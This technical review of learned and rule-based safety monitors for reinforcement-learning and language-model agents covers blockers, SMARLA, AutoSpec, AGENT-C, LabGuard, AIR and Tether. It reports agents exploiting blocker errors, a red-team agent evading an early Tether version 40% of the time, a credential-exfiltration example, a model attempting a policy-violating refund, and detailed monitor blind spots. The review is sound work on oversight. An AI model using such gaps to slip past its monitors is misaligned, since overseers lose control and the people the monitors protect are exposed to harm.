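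The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20. The agent still died about once every 10,000 frames. The first failure is the more important result because it shows that an agent will keep triggering a blocker's error once it finds one that benefits it, so the errors do not occur at random.

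A player could avert every catastrophe in these tests at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose such catastrophes so that the overseer would not need any skill at the game. But with a car moving at 3 m/s, the overseer has to intervene while the wall is still more than 2 m away. The blocker learns the correct stopping distance only if the overseer judges it correctly.

### The cost of labels

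Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For *Pong*, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The estimate is this low because an untrained agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so a person starting with such an agent would have needed about 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

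Labels therefore take the least effort to collect when the agent is most dangerous. The researchers estimate that *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, would require at least a year of supervision. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

They suggest several ways to reduce the human's workload, such as using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or calling the human only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar area. But a program that decides when to call the human must recognise every new danger, which is much the same problem the blocker has to solve.

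### SMARLA: predicting violations without stating a rule

*SMARLA* presents a monitor that learns from complete runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. It never states an invariant. Instead, it uses the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of the return from each available action. It works as follows:

1. Record many runs of the trained agent and label each according to whether it ended in a violation.
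2. Divide each Q-value by a chosen number d, round up, and treat states with identical results as the same. With d = 0.2, for example, Q-values of 1.31 and 1.38 both become 7.
3. Describe each run by the groups of states that the agent visited.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that a run is unsafe.
5. While the agent acts, update the estimate after each step. Raise an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

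The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs for each of three simulated tasks. A run was unsafe if the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre in Cart-Pole, if the car crossed the left border in Mountain-Car, or if the car hit another vehicle in Highway Driving. "Lead time" is the number of steps between the alarm and the violation.

| Task | Training runs (unsafe) | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average lead time | Shortest lead time |
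|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 2,200 (215) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 steps | 67 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 2,200 (279) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway Driving | 4,000 (222) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 steps | 1 step |

The results on the first two tasks are impressive, but Highway Driving, which is closest to a real application, was much harder. The monitor missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Counting how often the agent visited each group of states improved the predictions later in a run but increased false alarms to 67.

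The researchers let every run continue after an alarm to see how it ended. The experiment therefore shows how much warning the monitor gives, but not whether the agent could have used that warning to avoid the violation. A person would still have to design the response, because the monitor doesn't identify the broken condition or a safe alternative action.

The monitor is easy to apply because it uses Q-values and doesn't have to process images or other raw inputs. But if the agent hasn't learned to recognise a hazard, it may assign the same Q-values to a dangerous state and a harmless one, and the monitor then cannot distinguish them. Further training also changes the Q-values, so a developer would probably have to retrain the monitor after each update.

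The confidence interval also captures less uncertainty than it might appear to. Its width depends on the disagreement among the decision trees divided by the square root of their number, so using four times as many trees would roughly halve it without adding any data. If all the trees learned from runs that lacked a particular hazard, they could agree closely and still be wrong.

### From a learned constraint to a monitor

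A designer who wants to use a learned constraint as a monitor needs to know how often it will miss a danger. Zhang and colleagues observe that inverse constrained reinforcement learning offers few guarantees of accuracy. Testing can put a statistical bound on the miss rate, but a useful bound requires many examples. If a blocker catches all of 120 attempted catastrophes in a separate test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. After learning *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues' agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 attempts in 100 million frames, and a blocker with a 2.5% miss rate would let about 25 of them through.

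Showing that the blocker's miss rate is below 0.01% would require it to catch about 30,000 catastrophes in a row. At the labelling speed in *Pong*, collecting them would take about 46 days of continuous work with an untrained agent, or 76 years with a trained one. Even then, the bound would apply only if later catastrophes resembled those in the test. This assumption failed in *Road Runner*, where the agent found a new way to die.

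As with ProbGuard's recorded runs, rare dangers may not appear in the data at all, so whether the agent avoids them depends on how the method treats unfamiliar situations. Anwar and colleagues' network tends to allow them. The monitor in *SMARLA* can either stop the agent or ignore the unfamiliar state, and the researchers chose to ignore such states because few appeared in their tests. Ignoring them by default is risky in deployment, where an unfamiliar state may be the only sign of a new hazard. Forbidding everything unfamiliar is also impractical, because the agent could then do only what the demonstrators did.

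Finally, these training methods don't ensure that the agent has a safe action in every state the monitor allows. In one of their schemes, Saunders and colleagues never block the action that the blocker rates as least likely to be catastrophic. The agent therefore always has an action available, but that action may be catastrophic if all the others are too.

With an environment model, a designer can instead treat the learned constraint as the set of forbidden states and compute a shield from it. For continuous systems, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a control barrier function, which is a barrier certificate for a system whose controller can still choose among actions. If the function then passes verification for every state inside the boundary, those states form a controlled invariant set.

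This check cannot correct errors in the learned constraint. If the constraint misses a danger, the shield will keep the agent inside a set that still contains that danger. If the constraint bans too much, the computation may delete the agent's starting state, in which case no shield exists.

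## Rules for language-model agents, drafted and revised by machine

Language-model agents, like those Ray studied, act by calling tools. Developers often train the underlying model partly by reinforcement learning, which *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) lists among the main ways of making agents safer. Nobody has a full model of what a terminal command or a web request can lead to, so a program cannot compute a shield for these agents by solving a game. People write rules about tool calls instead, and many of these rules start as policies for human staff. The rules go out of date when a developer adds a tool or updates the model. Several recent systems automatically revise such rules or turn them into monitors.

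### Revising a rule from labelled runs

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts wrote and revises them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules are written in AgentSpec, a language from the group that later built ProbGuard. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a single event, such as whether a command deletes files. Programmers write each predicate as a function, and each domain has between 16 and 24 of them. A run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events, so the invariant is that no event satisfies a rule.

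AutoSpec is another form of counterexample-guided synthesis. It repeats these steps:

1. Apply the current rules to all the labelled runs, and collect the false alarms and the misses.
2. Find the smallest combination of predicates that holds in every missed run and in no falsely flagged run. AutoSpec does this by inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest logical rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples.
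3. Turn these predicates into edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a separate rule.
4. Test the edited rule sets on all the labelled runs, and keep the best one if it scores higher than the current rules. Otherwise stop.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs of an agent that writes and executes code. The first rule flags every network call:

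net_call

Nine of the false alarms are scripts that use a package manager, which contacts the network to install software. AutoSpec therefore adds an exception:

net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr

This rule still misses a script that sends credentials to an outside host. The script reaches the network through a separate process, which the net_call predicate does not detect. AutoSpec finds two predicates that pick out this script and adds them as a second branch:

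(net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

| Rule | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every network call | 9 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| With the package-manager exception | 9 of 10 | 3 of 15 |
| With the credentials branch | 10 of 10 | 3 of 15 |

The paper reports nine package-manager scripts, one missed script, and a precision (the share of alarms that are justified) of 75% after the first edit. The other counts follow from these if the last edit adds no false alarms.

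The exception is broader than the evidence supports. It exempts every script that uses a package manager, even one that installs malicious software, because no unsafe run in this small set showed a need to narrow it.

The credentials branch has a different weakness, which is that a rule tests only one event at a time. In the paper's worked version, the script reads the credentials at one step and contacts the outside host at another, so neither event satisfies both predicates. The branch fires only if one of the predicates also takes earlier events into account. Ma and colleagues note that programmers can write predicates that do this, so the combination the machine finds works only if a person has built that history into a predicate.

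### How much the revisions helped

Ma and colleagues evaluated AutoSpec on 291 recorded runs, 191 by a coding agent and 100 by a simulated household robot. Of the coding agent's runs, 91 were unsafe runs from RedCode-Exec, an existing benchmark of risky code. Of the robot's runs, 52 were unsafe. They compared AutoSpec with the original expert rules, random edits to those rules, a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple statistics, and a language model that saw ten labelled examples.

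| Method | Coding: false alarms | Coding: misses | Household: false alarms | Household: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Random edits | 32 | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Language-model classifier | 0 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The expert rules were too broad for the coding agent and too narrow for the robot, and AutoSpec corrected both problems. However, these numbers probably overstate its accuracy on new runs. Ma and colleagues say they come from runs not used in the revision, but the household results cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. AutoSpec's overall scores in both domains are also identical to its scores on the runs it learned from. In the coding results, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe runs, while the other methods' figures imply 38.

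In a more informative test, AutoSpec revised the rules using 70% of the runs, and the researchers tested them on the remaining 30%. For coding, every alarm was justified and the rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe runs. For the robot, they caught 88.9%, but only 80% of the alarms were justified. With 30 test runs, the rules probably caught 16 of 18 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4 of 12 safe ones. A false-alarm rate of one in three would be a serious problem for a household robot, although 12 safe runs are too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

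The safe coding runs may also have been unusually easy to tell from the unsafe ones. GPT-5.1-Codex generated them from prompts that asked for harmless versions of the risky tasks that would not trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from predicates of this kind, so the dataset partly separates safe runs from unsafe ones in advance. Ordinary work would include more borderline cases, such as a script that legitimately reads a password file.

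Logic programming seems to improve AutoSpec's rules. Ma and colleagues measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe runs caught. In the household domain, AutoSpec started from the expert rules and reached 0.93 with logic programming and 0.76 without it. The paper's headline result, a score 4.8 times higher with logic programming, comes from the coding domain, where both versions started from a rule that never fired. That result shows that logic programming helps build rules almost from nothing, which is not AutoSpec's intended use.

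The rules are also easy to read. Ten practitioners compared them with the language-model classifier's explanations and preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons, with 19 ties. However, the practitioners could already see whether each run was safe, so the study does not show whether they would notice a faulty rule before deploying it.

AutoSpec accepts a revision only if it scores higher on the labelled runs than the previous rules did, but this does not guarantee better results on later runs. In the experiments, the rules also only classified recorded runs, and Ray's tests showed that an agent may behave differently once a gate starts to block its calls. AutoSpec cannot fix a missed run if no combination of predicates separates it from the safe ones. Ma and colleagues point out that a programmer can at least use such failures to see where a new predicate is needed.

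### Translating a policy into a formula

A designer can start from a written policy instead of waiting for labelled mistakes. The resulting formula may differ from the policy, as several of WiseML's formulas differed from their prose.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. A rule can require one call before another and can depend on stored data, such as which customer placed an order. When the agent proposes a call, AGENT-C adds it to the trace and checks whether the longer trace still satisfies the rules. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

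If the check fails, the language model has to generate something else. With an open model, AGENT-C can go back and replace a single argument of the call. This requires the probability of every possible next token, which companies do not reveal for their closed models. For those models, AGENT-C has the model generate the whole call again. It stops after a limited number of attempts.

One of the paper's examples is a shop's customer-service agent. The policy says that the agent must confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and zip code, before it starts any task. The published formula requires the following before the agent looks up an order:

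- The agent has successfully looked up the user by email.
- The order exists.
- It belongs to that user.

This formula is stricter than the policy in one respect, because it blocks the lookup for a customer who gave a name and zip code. But it is narrower, since it covers one tool while the policy covers every task. A complete set of rules would need similar formulas for the other tools and a second way to identify the customer.

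Another policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula checks whether the payment method is the original one or its identifier contains "gift_card". The monitor would therefore accept any identifier with that text, whether or not the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the shop's refund software might reject a false one. Kamath and colleagues call this formula a faithful translation of the policy.

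The formula stops the attack in the paper's example, in which a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted this refund even though its instructions contained the policy.

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. "Utility" is the share of tasks the agent completed while complying with the policy.

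| Model | Conformance without AGENT-C | Conformance with AGENT-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

If the benchmark scores conformance by the same formulas that the solver enforces, the 100% score follows from the design and is no evidence that the formulas capture the policy. The gain in utility is more informative, because a monitor that blocks calls could easily have made the agent less useful. The gain was larger for a weaker model, the open Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the shop tasks was 25.5% without a monitor, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with AGENT-C.

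The researchers also report that leading language models can translate policies into AGENT-C's rule language. This would save work, but someone would still have to check for differences like those in the two published formulas.

### Filling in a form

A translator that can write any formula can make many kinds of mistake. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, limit the possibilities by having a language model fill in six fields. Their system converts written laboratory rules into monitors for a robot in a simulated chemistry laboratory. For hydrochloric acid, one rule reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", and its translation is:

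| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler uses the type of constraint to select a check from a library that programmers wrote. It then fills in details such as the substances and any numerical limits. If the form is invalid or the library has no suitable check, the compiler rejects the rule. Rejecting a rule is safer than building a monitor that does something else, provided that someone reads the rejections. Otherwise, the robot runs without that rule.

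Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and other sources, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. Five annotators reviewed each one. The researchers then trained a small language model on the examples and added fixed rules for recognising the names of substances. On rules from a source not used in training, the resulting translator was fairly good at identifying which actions a rule covers, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time.

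In simulation, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% after the language model was trained to translate. In both cases, the robot had monitors that the compiler built from the model's translations. With monitors built from simple text patterns, the figure was 34.2%, so the trained translator's advantage over this simpler method is about 10 percentage points. The safety layer itself logs these events, so the count may omit hazards it cannot detect.

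In a replay of 70 dangerous and 30 safe scenarios, monitors compiled from the annotators' own translations caught 54 of the 70 dangers. The other 16 need checks that the library lacks, such as tracking the heat from a chemical reaction. Monitors compiled from the machine's translations caught 41, so translation errors account for 13 of their 29 misses and missing checks for the other 16.

When the rules came from unfamiliar sources, the share of dangers caught by the machine's translations fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%, even though the overlap between its conditions and the correct ones fell from 87.5% to 20.4%. Yang and colleagues explain that if the translator identifies the right actions and substances, the fixed checks recover much of the remaining meaning. This suggests that much of the system's ability to catch dangers came from the library of checks that programmers had already written.

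The researchers also attached the monitors to a robot controller that had learned by imitating demonstrations. The monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce task success. In a separate pouring test, scored independently of the safety layer, the complete system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. But a filter on the robot's position and speed, which does not depend on the written rules, reduced them to 0.9 on its own. None of the experiments involved a physical robot, so they leave out sensor noise and calibration errors.

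### Drafting rules in plain English

AIR uses no formulas. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes an incident in plain English, and lists steps to limit the damage. After each call to that tool, the agent inspects its surroundings to judge whether the incident has happened. If it has, the agent carries out the steps and then drafts a second rule to check its future plans against.

In one example, an agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The agent deletes the copy and drafts a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders. The rule is easier to check against a plan, but its meaning has changed. It blocks copies of harmless system files and allows copies of sensitive files stored elsewhere.

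Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to draft the initial incident rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by human developers, and examples of risky tasks from the test datasets. They used its rules without correcting them. The table shows how many of the incidents each set of rules detected. The number of incidents differs because the two sets ran separately.

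| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules drafted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 542 of 567 (95.6%) | 471 of 557 (84.6%) |
| Household robot | 143 of 143 (100%) | 143 of 149 (96.0%) |
| Computer-use agent | 44 of 47 (93.6%) | 39 of 44 (88.6%) |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the drafted rules are nearly as effective as the hand-written ones. For the coding agent, however, the drafted rules missed more than three times the share of incidents that the hand-written rules did. The drafted rules could do worse on unfamiliar risks, because GPT-5 had seen examples from the same datasets.

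Some of the drafted rules were too specific, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which missed other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract. For example, a rule that a microwave may cause a fire hazard identifies no particular behaviour and leads to false alarms. GPT-5 also proposed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

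The paper reports no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe computer tasks, but only for the hand-written rules. The computer-use agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. Even for the household robot, zero false alarms in 50 tasks is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. With the checks running, safe household tasks took 44% longer and safe computer tasks took 40% longer.

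Xiao and colleagues tested whether the agent's own drafted rules prevent repeated incidents by running the same tasks three times and letting the agent add or refine rules after each incident. For the coding agent, 100 tasks produced 54 incidents in the first round, 6 in the second and none in the third. This shows the agent can learn to avoid incidents it has already caused, but it is weaker evidence that the rules work on new tasks. Without a test on safe tasks, the experiment also does not show how much harmless work the rules would block.

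AIR does not prove anything about its monitors. The agent has to interpret both the rule and the situation, so a monitor can fail even if the rule is right. AGENT-C instead uses a solver to decide whether a call satisfies a rule, so repeating the check gives the same answer. AIR's agent also looks for an incident only after acting, so its initial rules can limit harm but cannot keep an invariant true at every step.

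### Matching a rule to what the agent does

A precise rule helps only if the monitor can tell when its terms apply. AIR's microwave rule failed because it named a fork instead of a kind of object. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving objects general tags such as "flammable" and "heat source". One rule about keeping flammable things away from heat then covers a rag beside a stove and any other pair of objects with those tags. But a vision-language model has to keep track of the objects and where they are, so the rule won't fire if the model doesn't detect the rag.

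For an agent that uses a terminal, even the text of a command may not reveal what the command does. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give the following example. A company's inventory is in a sensitive file, and the agent may send harmless reports to an outside website. The agent takes three steps:

1. It uploads a report to the website.
2. It copies the inventory into the report file.
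3. It uploads the report file again.

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, but only the first is acceptable. A monitor that looks at each command separately has to allow both or block both.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities built Tether, which runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. Tether records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

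Each file is also labeled public, internal, sensitive or secret. Step 2 copies the label along with the data, so the report becomes sensitive and Tether blocks step 3. The same rule works if the agent first moves the inventory through several other files. AutoSpec's credentials branch also needs this kind of memory, but a programmer has to build it into a predicate.

System calls do not show exactly which data ended up where, so if a program reads file A and then writes to file B, Tether assumes that data from A may have reached B. This makes Tether less likely to miss a leak but causes false alarms. For example, a search through every file on a computer counts as reading the secret ones, even if the agent never uses their contents.

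### What Tether proves

Tether's policy for the experiments has 24 rules, too many for a reader to reliably rule out gaps by inspection. Sistla and colleagues therefore stated seven invariants that the rules should guarantee together and proved them in Lean 4. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, as in LLM2Cert.

One invariant is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text that its language model can see. The context has a label too, which starts no higher than "sensitive". The central part of the proof is an induction on the agent's actions:

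- Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the context's label.
- When either happens, the new label is the higher of the old label and the label of the incoming data.
- The policy blocks both actions if the incoming data is secret.

So if the label is at most "sensitive" before a permitted action, it is at most "sensitive" afterwards. The states with such a label form an inductive invariant. Here the policy takes the place of the controller, and the proof holds whatever action the agent proposes. A developer can therefore retrain or replace the language model without repeating the proof.

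This guarantee depends on a person labeling the files correctly, because the invariant does not protect a secret file labeled "public". The proof is also about abstract actions, so it holds for a real computer only if Tether translates system calls correctly.

Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated chains of file operations with known data flows, carried out each operation in a randomly chosen way, and checked whether Tether gave the same verdict as it did for the known flow. They also instructed another agent to get around Tether in ten tasks. The agent's success rate was 40% against an early version and 0% against the third, after the researchers had fixed the faults they found. The 40% rate shows that the proofs alone did not make Tether secure. The 0% rate is encouraging, but it covers only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment.

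### How Tether performed

Tether's developers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system-administration tasks, some of which included a hidden harmful goal. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor for the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

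| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

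Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On the second, Auto Mode with the policy missed two harmful runs but blocked only a third as many harmless ones as Tether did, so the choice between them depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful run compared with blocking a harmless one.

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, leaving out those that used databases or background processes. A stricter policy can block databases and background processes altogether, but it would also block their legitimate uses. Sistla and colleagues estimate that a further 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second require a judgement about content. For example, an agent might insert malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Tether's rules cannot detect this because they concern only where data goes and which files change.

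The false-alarm rates may also be too low, because the researchers refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs. A language model wrote the first draft, and they revised it until it satisfied the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. They set the file labels and permitted websites from each task's description, without using information about the hidden goals, but a new set of tasks would still be a fairer test.

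Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files and 7 from contact with websites not listed in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider both kinds correct applications of the policy and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead of blocking. The other 17 came from commands that opened sensitive or secret files, such as searches of the whole computer.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked runs are harmless. Tether blocked 4.7% of harmless runs across both benchmarks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack it caught, and a user who approved each request out of habit might approve the attack too.
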